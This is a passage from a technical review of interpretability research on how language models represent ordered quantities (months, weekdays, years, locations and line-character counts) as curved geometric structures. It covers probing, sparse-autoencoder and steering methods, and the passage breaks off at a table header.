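For one coordinate, the bound guarantees an R² of at least 0.76 with six components, or three pairs of waves, and the exact figure is 0.83. A flat map with two coordinates needs many more components, because there are more slow waves in two dimensions than in one. The bound guarantees an R² of 0.9 with 14 components for one coordinate and with about 145 for a map.

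The proof assumes translation symmetry, evenly spaced values, vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce all of M, and slower waves that are at least as large as faster ones. It also assumes that the cut-off *r* doesn't separate a sine wave from its cosine. The bound applies to the best fit to known values, so it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on new ones.

Karkada and colleagues tested the predicted rate on Wikipedia word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, training each probe on 60 years and testing it on 60 others. The training error fell about as fast as the theory predicts, although the proof covers only ranges that wrap around, and years do not. When the number of components reached 60, the probes could fit their training years perfectly and the test error rose sharply. A ridge penalty prevented this rise.

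### Removing the months' own statistics

The circle of months depends on more than how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues replaced the co-occurrence of every pair of months with the value expected by chance, so that M was 0 for those pairs, and then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original co-occurrences.

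The information survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August", so months that share these neighbours end up with similar vectors. In a smaller test, the twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle without any month-month co-occurrences. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" weren't enough, because they don't vary with the season. The information about places in Barenholtz's static vectors was also spread over many words.

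The vectors have only 1,000 dimensions, so they keep just the strongest patterns in the vocabulary, and changing 144 of 625 million entries barely affects those patterns. Vectors with as many dimensions as the vocabulary could have reproduced the zeros between months exactly. The test therefore shows that the circle doesn't depend on month-month co-occurrences, but the result also relies on the vectors being compressed.

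The match between the predicted and observed waves is weaker evidence about their cause. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's result that PCA finds waves in many kinds of smooth data, whatever process produced the data. But Karkada and colleagues predict more than the presence of waves. They estimate σ from the text and use it to derive the waves' frequencies and relative sizes. They usually can't predict the absolute sizes, and they attribute this to a simplifying assumption that doesn't hold for real co-occurrence data.

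### Distance along the curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) ask what distances between activations mean when the code is curved. They use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

They assume that each value has its own direction, that directions change continuously with the value, and that the cosine similarity between two values a small difference *d* apart is roughly 1 − *cd*² for some constant *c*. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which here is about 2*cd*², so the distance between close neighbours is about √(2*c*) × *d*. Any stretch of the curve consists of many such small steps, so its length is √(2*c*) times the change in the quantity,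 however much the curve bends.

Distance along the curve is proportional to the difference between values, but straight-line distance is not. On the three-quarter circle with radius 1, the distance along the arc is 3.1 from −2 to 2 and 4.7 from −3 to 3, which matches the 4 to 6 ratio of the differences. The straight-line distances are 2.0 and 1.4, so the pair with the larger difference is closer together. Cosine similarity is therefore a good guide to which values are neighbours but can mislead about values that are far apart.

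To test this, Modell and colleagues used GPT-2 small's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, after a sparse autoencoder had isolated the part that encodes the year. They linked each activation to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. The order of the years along the curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order, but recent years lay further apart than earlier ones.

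Modell and colleagues then tried the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. Distances on this scale correlated at 0.99 with distances along the curve. The scale gives the decade from 1989 to 1999 4.6 times as much of the curve as the decade from 1900 to 1910. They chose it after equal spacing had failed, so the close fit is less convincing than a successful prediction made in advance would be. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text embedding model, equal spacing around a loop fit well, with a correlation of 0.97. This fit required keeping only the first few principal components, and the discarded ones also had clear structure.

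The result for GPT-2 is also evidence against exact translation symmetry. Under that symmetry, similarity would depend only on the number of years between two dates, so every decade would take up the same length of curve. Karkada and colleagues found another departure from it in Wikipedia, where the many articles about the two world wars put kinks in the curve of years.

### Why curvature helps

A straight or gently curved code would be enough if a network only needed to read off a quantity. Extra bends make neighbouring values easier to tell apart and let a linear readout recover more functions of the quantity.

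Gurnee and colleagues argue that if a network places 150 values along a ray with a fixed gap between neighbours, the longest vector has to be many times longer than the shortest. A transformer also rescales activations to a standard length before each layer uses them. This largely removes differences in length and leaves only differences in angle, which can't exceed 180 degrees for points on a straight line.

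Suppose the 150 values lie along a half circle of radius 1. Neighbours are then about 1.2 degrees apart, a distance of 0.02, so a little noise will make them hard to tell apart. Now suppose half of each vector's squared length comes from this arc and the other half from a circle that completes a turn every ten values. Neighbours are 36 degrees apart on the second circle, so the distance between them rises to 0.44, about 20 times as much, while every vector still has length 1.

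The drawback is that values ten apart fall on the same point of the fast circle, so only the slow arc separates them. The distance from 40 to 50 is 0.15, which is less than the distance from 40 to 41. With enough noise, such a code would produce errors of ten more often than errors of one, a pattern also seen in GPT-J's addition mistakes. Adding circles with other periods can reduce this problem but uses more dimensions.

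Gurnee and colleagues found that ripples also arise when many values have to fit into few dimensions. They simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. As two points got farther apart along the curve, their similarity fell below zero and then rose again. A rippled curve in a network could therefore reflect the statistics of text, an efficient use of limited space, or both.

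Both explanations may be incomplete. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) found that models also form geometric codes when they memorise facts without statistical redundancy, even where a lookup table would be just as compact and easier to find.

A curved code helps linear readouts because layers begin by taking weighted sums. On a straight line, any weighted sum of coordinates rises steadily with the quantity, falls steadily or stays constant, so it can't pick out values in the middle. Suppose instead that a network encodes a temperature *z* as the point (z, z²), which lies on a parabola. The weights −40 and 1, plus a constant of 400, give z² − 40z + 400, or (z − 20)². This grows as the temperature moves away from 20 degrees in either direction, so a later layer could use it to detect comfortable weather. Modell and colleagues generalize this to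 curves that bend through more dimensions, which can make polynomials of any chosen order linearly readable.

Curvature also helps a model compare two quantities. Attention compares vectors through dot products. With numbers on a line, the dot product of 40 with itself is 1,600 and that of 40 with 50 is 2,000, so the closest match doesn't get the largest score. On an arc of a unit circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between two points, which is largest when the values are equal.

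### From word vectors to transformers

Karkada and colleagues prove their results for static word embeddings, while a transformer changes a word's vector according to its context. They found curves close to their predictions in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, but they didn't retrain it on altered text. The experiment with the months therefore supports a causal claim only about static embeddings.

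The theory does not explain how context changes a word's representation, as with the word "May". In static embeddings, its vector lies off the circle of months because "may" is also a verb. Karkada and colleagues excluded it when they computed the components for the months. When they gave Gemma only the name of a month, "May" stayed out of place through all the layers. When they wrote "The month of the year is May", it moved towards its place on the circle over successive layers.

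Some of the structure in Gemma also comes from how it splits text into tokens. It tokenizes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations although they are a century apart. For US states, the largest component mostly separated names with two tokens, such as "New York", from the rest. Karkada and colleagues left this component out of their comparison with the map.

Instructions in the prompt can change the geometry much more. *Context Is King* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models rules that placed familiar words, such as weekdays, in a new arrangement. The same words could form a cycle or a branching tree. In capable models, the activations' geometry had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.9 to the arrangement in the prompt and near zero to the usual one. In smaller models this effect was weaker or reversed. The larger models also built such arrangements from meaningless tokens,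 for which training text supplies no co-occurrences.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the geometry in Gemma 2 models depends on the task in the prompt. Karkada and colleagues suggest that a transformer might compute co-occurrences within the prompt, which could explain why models form grids after reading random walks on a grid. This explanation fits less well when the prompt states a rule in words, because the rule doesn't supply repeated pairings to count.

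A probe's weights rebuild a quantity from its waves correctly only where the waves keep their usual arrangement. If a prompt defines a new order for the weekdays, a probe trained on ordinary text could return the wrong day even when the model follows the new order correctly.

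## How can a probe recover the curve itself?

A ridge probe returns one number per activation, so its output alone can't show the shape of the code. The simplest way to see the shape is to average the activations for each value and plot the averages. In a related method, Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier on character counts, with one weight vector for each of 150 counts. Six principal components captured 82% of the variation among these vectors. Both methods treat neighbouring values as separate categories, so they need many examples of every value. Some newer methods assume that nearby values have similar activations, others test a shape that the researcher proposes, and others use no labels.

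### The Manifold Probe

An ordinary regression probe has a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's Manifold Probe learns the target as well. It looks for functions of the year that a weighted sum of activation coordinates can predict. If the code is curved, these functions act as the curve's coordinates, so finding them recovers its shape. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a flexible family of functions f. Modell builds them from cubic splines, which are short pieces of cubic polynomials joined smoothly.
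2. Find the function f, the weights w and the constant b that minimise the objective below. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data.
3. Search for further functions in the same way, each uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.
4. Regress the activations on each function to find the direction u along which the network encodes it. The curve is then φ(y) = u₁f₁(y) + u₂f₂(y) + …

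With h for the activation and y for the true value, as before, the objective is

Σ (f(yᵢ) − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(y)² dy

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is the usual ridge penalty. The third penalises bending, so a straight function receives no penalty and one that wiggles from year to year receives a large one. Without the requirement on the variance, the probe could reach a perfect score by setting both f and w to zero.

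Suppose a network encodes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 as points (y, y²) on a parabola. A ridge probe for y would get an R² of 1 from the first coordinate but would not detect the second. The Manifold Probe finds two functions of y that it can predict perfectly from the activations, y/1.41 and (y² − 2)/1.67. It ranks the straight one first because it penalizes bending. Regressing the activations on these functions gives the directions (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.67). Multiplying each function by its direction and adding the results gives (y, y² − 2), the original parabola shifted to have a mean of zero. No third function is predictable, so the curve occupies two dimensions.

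For fixed penalties, the solution has a closed form. In practice, Modell alternates between two ridge regressions, one for w with f fixed and one for f with w fixed, and chooses the penalties from the data along the way.

### Release years and US places

Modell tested the probe on Llama-2-7B with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the mainland US. Modell trained the probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half.

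For release dates, the most predictable function was almost the year itself, so its R² was close to that of an ordinary ridge probe at every layer. The other functions show that the code is also curved. For places, three functions were much easier to predict than the rest, and the best of them had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude. This supports the suggestion that the model uses other coordinates for location. But the most predictable function isn't necessarily the most detailed. If a network encoded only broad regions, a function that was constant within each region and jumped between them would be easier to predict than latitude.

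Modell then rotated the functions so that each was close to zero for most values. Five rotated date functions separated the decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test data. Many of the 32 rotated place functions peaked over a single US state. The model may have a separate feature for each state, or it may have a smooth map, since smooth waves can add up to a local peak and the rotation is designed to find such peaks.

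For the steering experiment, Modell fitted a three-dimensional curve at each layer and chose 1,400 works from the test data. At the last token of each title, Modell added 100 times the curve's vector for a target year to the activation. Modell measured success by the probability that the model gave a release year within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layers 8 and 14, weakened sharply after layer 15 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. The effect was partial and depended heavily on the target year. The model still almost always answered with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. Modell didn't compare this method with steering along one straight direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the curve's bends matter.

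### Testing proposed shapes

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of candidate shapes. The researcher defines each shape by how far apart any two values should be. In the table, δ is the difference between two labels on a scale from 0 to 1. If the labels are dates, the last two columns give the distance from New Year's Day to midsummer and to New Year's Eve.

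| Shape | Distance | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half circle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π × the smaller of δ and 1 − δ) | 2 | 0 |
| Separate clusters | 1 if the labels differ | 1 | 1 |

A logarithmic line uses the difference between the logarithms of the labels. For each shape, classical multidimensional scaling computes coordinates that reproduce the desired distances as closely as possible. A ridge regression then learns to predict these coordinates from the activations. The score is the stress on new examples:

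S = Σ (projected distance − desired distance)² / Σ (desired distance)²

For example, if the desired distances are 1 and 2 and the projected ones are 1.1 and 1.8, the stress is 0.05/5, or 0.01. Lower stress means a better fit.

Tiblias and colleagues wrote prompts that mention three people and end in a question, such as who took a bus first. They read the activation at the last token and kept only prompts the model answered correctly. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the paper's logarithmic scores converted back to stress. The last column comes from a separate run with shuffled labels.

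| Quantity | Best shape | Stress, best shape | Stress, line | Stress, best shape, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | Circle | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Duration | Logarithmic line | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Time between repeated events | Logarithmic line | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Birth date, described by a historical event | Half circle | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Time of day | Circle | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

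The same shapes fitted best in the instruction-tuned Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. When the question was about seasons, the same dates formed four clusters instead of a circle. For cities, a sphere fitted best in all three models, with a stress of 0.10–0.12 compared with 0.12–0.14 for the next best shape. A sphere may help explain why Barenholtz's probes failed on held-out continents, since longitude isn't a weighted sum of the coordinates of a point on a sphere.

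Some of these wins are much stronger than others. The logarithmic lines for duration and repetition have a large lead, but the labels are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so Tiblias and colleagues warn that the compression may come from their dataset. The half circle for birth dates barely beats the line. With 500 resamplings of the data, even small differences were statistically significant, so significance doesn't show that a lead is large.

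Stress is also lower (better) for some shapes than others, even when the labels are shuffled. With shuffled labels, a circle scores 0.37 and a logarithmic line about 0.6, so part of a circle's advantage over a line comes from the measure. For time of day, the circle's 0.30 is well below the line's 0.49 but only slightly below the circle's score with shuffled labels. In Qwen, the circle's scores with real and shuffled labels are even closer, at 0.35 and 0.38. A clear circle appeared earlier in the prompt, at the token for the time itself.

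Testing with shuffled labels doesn't rule out every false shape. Suppose a network has an unrelated direction for each month. A linear projection can then place the twelve months on a circle, on a line or in any other shape, and new examples of the same months will fit just as well. Low stress for a circle is therefore weak evidence that the network uses one, unless other shapes fit clearly worse. The question about warm and cold months is an extreme case, because it has only two groups and almost every shape fitted them equally well.

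Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the activations at the first layer. Noise in the directions found by their method reduced accuracy, even when there were only two, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model uses information in those directions, but not that the information is arranged in a circle, because noise would also disrupt a set of unrelated points.

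### What sparse autoencoders do to a curve

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Each of its features has a fixed direction and a strength that can't be negative, and training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show why an autoencoder trained this way can split one curve among many features.

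On a circle of radius 1 with four features, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a point at 45 degrees needs two features at a strength of 0.71 each. If the penalty is the sum of the feature strengths, this point has a penalty of 1.41. Adding four more features halfway between the first four lowers its penalty to 1, and no point on the circle then has a penalty above 1.08. Further features reduce the penalty by smaller and smaller amounts.

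In experiments by Michaud and colleagues, a circle could take up dozens of features before the loss stopped improving. In their simulation of an autoencoder with 100 million features, one such curve took up so many features that the autoencoder learned only 3 million of the concepts in the data. However, splitting stopped early when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, and Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is closer to real networks.

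*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. An autoencoder captures a curve if a small, fixed group of features reconstructs all of it. It shatters the curve if each feature covers a separate stretch. It dilutes the curve if many overlapping features cover it and no small group can reconstruct all of it.

Capture is measured by picking features one at a time, each time choosing the direction that explains the most remaining variation along the curve, then setting all other features to zero and computing the R² of the reconstruction. Capture requires a high R² with no more features than the number of dimensions the curve spans, which is two for a circle. This standard is slightly too strict, because two features whose activations can't be negative reach only a wedge of the plane, so a circle around the origin needs at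 least three.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data, in which each sample was the sum of four known shapes. The autoencoder captured the shapes best when it could use about four features per sample. They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on temperature, age, colour, weekdays, years and other properties. R² kept rising as they included more features, well past the number of dimensions of each curve, so the curves were diluted across many features.

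In most autoencoders, some of the features for calendar years responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The digit features may partly reflect tokenization, since Llama has no single token for a four-digit year. A high reading on a decade feature means the year is close to that decade, not that it is late. A single feature can therefore be a poor measure of a quantity even if the full set reconstructs it well.

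This splitting preserves the curve. Bhalla and colleagues found that different autoencoders learned different features but arranged the points of each curve in very similar ways.

### Putting the pieces back together

Recovering a curve from a sparse autoencoder requires knowing which features belong to it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* grouped features with similar directions, but features that cover different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead record only whether each feature is active and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

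P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j depend on each other once the model has accounted for all the others. Two features tend to be active together if their J is positive, as in capture, and to exclude each other if it is negative, as in shattering. Features with strong links of either sign form a group.

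This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement error in scientific text. But the comparison with other grouping methods covered only three features for each of three properties, and Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround rather than a solution.

Block-sparse featurizers avoid the regrouping step by learning small sets of directions, called blocks, that switch on and off together. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports an R² of 0.93–0.97 for single blocks on artificial curves, compared with about 0.53 for a standard sparse autoencoder. Its results on real networks are for image models, so they don't show how well the method works on quantities in language models.

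Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, found a similar gain over single features, but a lower R², in a separate test with 128 artificial shapes:

| Method | R², independent concepts | R², correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, single features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features grouped by PCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
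| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The grouping methods could merge concepts that tended to occur together, while the block method was unaffected. But the block method still split some curves, usually between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes. A new rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90.

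### How a false curve can arise

| Method | Labels needed | Assumption about shape | Source of a false curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Probe | A value for every activation, perhaps tens of thousands | Smooth | Another property changes with the quantity |
| Supervised multidimensional scaling | A value for every activation; at most 500 per task in Tiblias and colleagues' study | One of the proposed shapes | The projection arranges unrelated directions into the proposed shape |
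| Sparse autoencoder with grouping | None, except to interpret the groups | Each feature is a direction | The grouping merges concepts that occur together |
| Block-sparse featurizer | None, except to interpret the blocks | Each concept fits in a few dimensions | One block combines separate concepts |

The Manifold Probe's guarantee assumes that the quantity is independent of everything else the activation encodes. Suppose a network encodes only whether a work is a song or a book, and songs make up 20% of the works in the first half of the period and 80% in the second. The probe can predict a function that rises between the two halves with an R² of 0.36, although the network encodes nothing about years. Testing on new works wouldn't reveal the problem because the same pattern holds there, but fitting the probe to songs and books separately would.

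A curve through averages can also lie far from every activation. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* raises this problem for its own results, which use the average activation for each value. If half the activations for each value y are at (y, 5) and half are at (y, −5), the averages form the straight line (y, 0), where there are no activations. The Manifold Probe's curve has the same weakness, although the probe's R² values come from individual activations.

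A probe may find a real curve that belongs to a quantity other than the one being probed. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested for this in three language models doing two-digit addition and multiplication. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the answer's last digit might instead be reading the product of the two factors' last digits. They compared named shapes with a smooth baseline, removed the directions of related quantities from the activations and repeated the comparison. They counted a shape as belonging to the probed quantity only if its advantage over the baseline grew after the removal.

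By this rule, 81% of 1,330 cases had inherited their shape from a related quantity. The rule is strict, because it counts a shape as inherited even if the shape loses only a little of its advantage. A quantity that depends entirely on another one on the list is also likely to fail, as the last digit of a product did in all 30 cases. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed the full set of tests, which also required a detectable signal, strong support for the shape and an effect on the model's output.

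The best shape also depended on which shapes were compared. Kumar and colleagues included a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the value. The ribbon had the most support in 1,208 of 1,457 comparisons, while a plain helix with a single period had the most support in only two.

Intervening on the model didn't reveal which quantity a shape belonged to. Removing a shape's directions clearly affected the output in 41% of the cases where the shape belonged to the probed quantity and 42% of those where it was inherited.

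## Does the model use the curve and the points between known values?

A smooth curve through the average activations for Monday and Tuesday includes points between them, even if the model never computes an activation there. Disrupting the curve's directions, as Tiblias and colleagues did with noise, can't show whether the model uses the curve's shape or whether those points mean anything. The best evidence about shape comes from a study of line breaks, and research on the days of the week has examined the points in between most closely.

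### Counting the characters on a line

Many texts, such as emails and source code, break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict when the next word won't fit on the line. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this without being given the number of characters in each token.

In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, and "aluminum" with its space and full stop would add ten, so the model should start a new line. In a matching example, the atomic number is 50 and the answer is "tin", which fits on the line. For larger tests, they removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually put the breaks in the right places.

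The average activations for the 150 character counts form a twisting curve, and six principal components account for 95% of its variation. The probe that classifies the counts was typically off by five characters, so the activations for neighbouring counts overlap.

Gurnee and colleagues also trained a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and found that ten of its 10 million features track the count. Each feature is active over a range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. For most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Together the ten features closely reproduce the whole curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Crosscoders of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, whereas the circles in Michaud and colleagues' simulations took up more and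 more features. A few of the crosscoder features did split according to line width.

### How attention compares two counts

The model also encodes the width of each finished line, on a similar curve, at the token for the line break. To find out how much space is left, it has to compare this width with the current count. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and an earlier token's activation by another. The dot product of the results determines how strongly the head attends to the earlier token:

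score = (W_Q h_current) · (W_K h_break)

Suppose a count of *i* lies on a circle at an angle of 2*i* degrees and a width of *k* lies at 2*k* degrees. Without rotation, the score is cos(2*k* − 2*i*), which is highest when the line is already full. If the matrix W_Q turns the count forward by 16 degrees, the score becomes cos(2(*k* − *i* − 8)), which is highest when eight characters are left. A straight-line code would have no such peak. The same rotation works for every width, so the score peaks at a count of 42 on a line of 50 and at 72 on a line of 80.

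Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they call boundary heads, whose matrices do this to the real curves. The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. For example, one head has nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. The model combines about three of these heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs places each amount of remaining space at a different point on a two-dimensional curve.

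Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular directions, and both curves are much straighter. The model only has to subtract the word's length from the remaining space. With 8 characters left, a word that needs 10 gives −2 and must go on a new line, while a word that needs 4 fits with 4 to spare. A flat boundary separates the two cases. Gurnee and colleagues derived this boundary from average activations, and on real text it predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the errors arose because the test used the true next word, which the model doesn't always predict.

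Many heads together produce the curve for the count. In the first layer, five important heads estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last break, at about four characters per token, and then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's average output moves along a nearly straight line, but the lines point in different directions, and the sum of the outputs follows a curve. These five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

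### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's directions from an early layer to test whether the model uses the count. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminium example, they also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the curve's six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

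These interventions show that the model uses the count, and the boundary heads are the evidence that it uses the curve's shape. The counts share about six dimensions, so a boundary head's matrix has to align them with the widths by sliding the whole curve along itself. If the 150 counts and 150 widths all had unrelated directions, the matrix could match each count to a width separately.

Knowing the mechanism also let Gurnee and colleagues predict a new kind of mistake. Some heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. Inserting it into the aluminium example drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the line-break prediction. The probability of a line break was originally 0.79, and most of the 180 two-character strings reduced it only moderately. The few that reduced it a lot were mostly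 common in code.

Gurnee and colleagues began with ordinary regression probes and made little progress. They write that they didn't yet know to separate the count from the line width, or that the model stores the width only at line breaks. The straight-line probe's high R² was correct but didn't show them either of these things.

### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same code in models with public weights. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the count. Accuracy in the table is the share of expected line breaks that the model predicted.

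| Model | Accuracy on line breaks | Best layer for the probe | R² at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 5 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 3 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (range for its family) | 18 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for its family) | 6 | 0.36 |

In every model except GPT-2, three principal components captured at least 94% of the variation among the average activations, and the stronger models' averages lay in the right order along a smooth curve. Individual sparse autoencoder features again peaked at particular counts instead of rising steadily. Size alone doesn't explain which models can do the task, since Pythia-410m did far better than the much larger GPT-2 XL.

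A high R² didn't guarantee that a model predicted line breaks well either. The probe did slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, although the smaller model predicted barely half as many breaks. Gemma-3-4B belongs to a family that predicts them well, yet its R² was only 0.49. The curve's shape may partly explain low scores. In Llama and Qwen, the first two components make almost a full turn over the 150 characters, which a linear probe reads badly.

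T-Tech and the original study found the count clearest at different layers. Gurnee and colleagues could read it almost perfectly after layer 1, but in the open models T-Tech tested, the best layer was never one of the first two. The models may explain this difference, but the datasets also differ. T-Tech wrapped every line at 150 characters, so the count and the remaining space always add up to about 150, and a probe for one is also a probe for the other. The later peaks could come partly from the remaining space, which Claude 3.5 Haiku computes after the count. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the line width.

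T-Tech didn't intervene on any model. Its results confirm that the curve exists outside Claude, but not that open models rotate it to compare counts.

### Moving a weekday around its circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which found the circular codes for weekdays and months, also tested whether models use them, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

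The researchers fitted a circular probe to the activation at the day's token, then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle. Moving it from Monday to Thursday, for example, should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts so that the model couldn't get the original day from it. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

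These results show that later layers use the position on the circle to identify which day the question is about. But having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can do the task. GPT-2 has one too, and it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about what guessing would give.

The researchers also examined whether the circle is continuous. Ordinary mentions of weekdays form seven clusters with nothing between them. But when the text contained "very early on Monday" or "very late on Monday", Mistral's activation shifted towards Sunday or Tuesday, respectively. The researchers took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. They showed the shift only in a plot and didn't test whether it affects the model's output.

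### Adding in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama-3.1-8B solves calendar problems by ordinary addition. To work out which month is six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. A model that found the day three days after Friday by rotating around the weekday circle would be using the circle's shape, as Claude uses the curve of counts.

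The researchers trained small sets of directions, with each set carrying one variable, such as the starting month. Swapping the activation along one set between two prompts should swap only that variable. Just before the second step of layer 18, swaps of the starting month or day at the last token worked more than 95% of the time. Just after that step, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer began to work. The model therefore combines the two inputs in that step. But a circular probe couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22–25.

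To identify what the model computes at layer 18, the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Similar transfers worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers from months gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, over 60% of the time. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers, so the model hadn't yet converted the total into a month at layer 18.

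The transfers also help explain some of the model's mistakes. For prompts the model answered wrongly, the copied activation still gave the correct sum 63% of the time (for example, 30 for "twenty months after October"). The model often added correctly and then failed to convert a large total into a month.

The model computes the sum using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, like those in the number helix, rather than 7 or 12. Probes trained only on ordinary addition could steer its answers about months, weekdays and hours, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times their usual size. They also found that 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, do most of the addition. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

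The two papers' results are compatible, although they studied different versions of Llama. The weekday circle at the day's token identifies the day, and the model does the addition later, at the last token and on other circles. Moving an activation around the weekday circle changes the answer because it changes an input to the sum. So the model can use positions on a circle without using the circle's shape to compute. The evidence comes from a single model and covers only questions that count forwards, and the researchers didn't work out how the model turns a sum of 14 into February.

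### Steering along the curve or straight across

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested how a model behaves along a path from one value to another. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and averaged its layer 28 activations for each answer. They then moved the activations from one average to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along a smooth curve through all the averages.

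Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer was Monday, then Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. To measure the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities and added up how far the outputs along each path strayed from it. They also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would produce outputs along this second curve. The last two columns of the table show how closely the paths found this way and the straight lines each matched the original activation curve.

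| Quantity | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path | R², path found from outputs | R², straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
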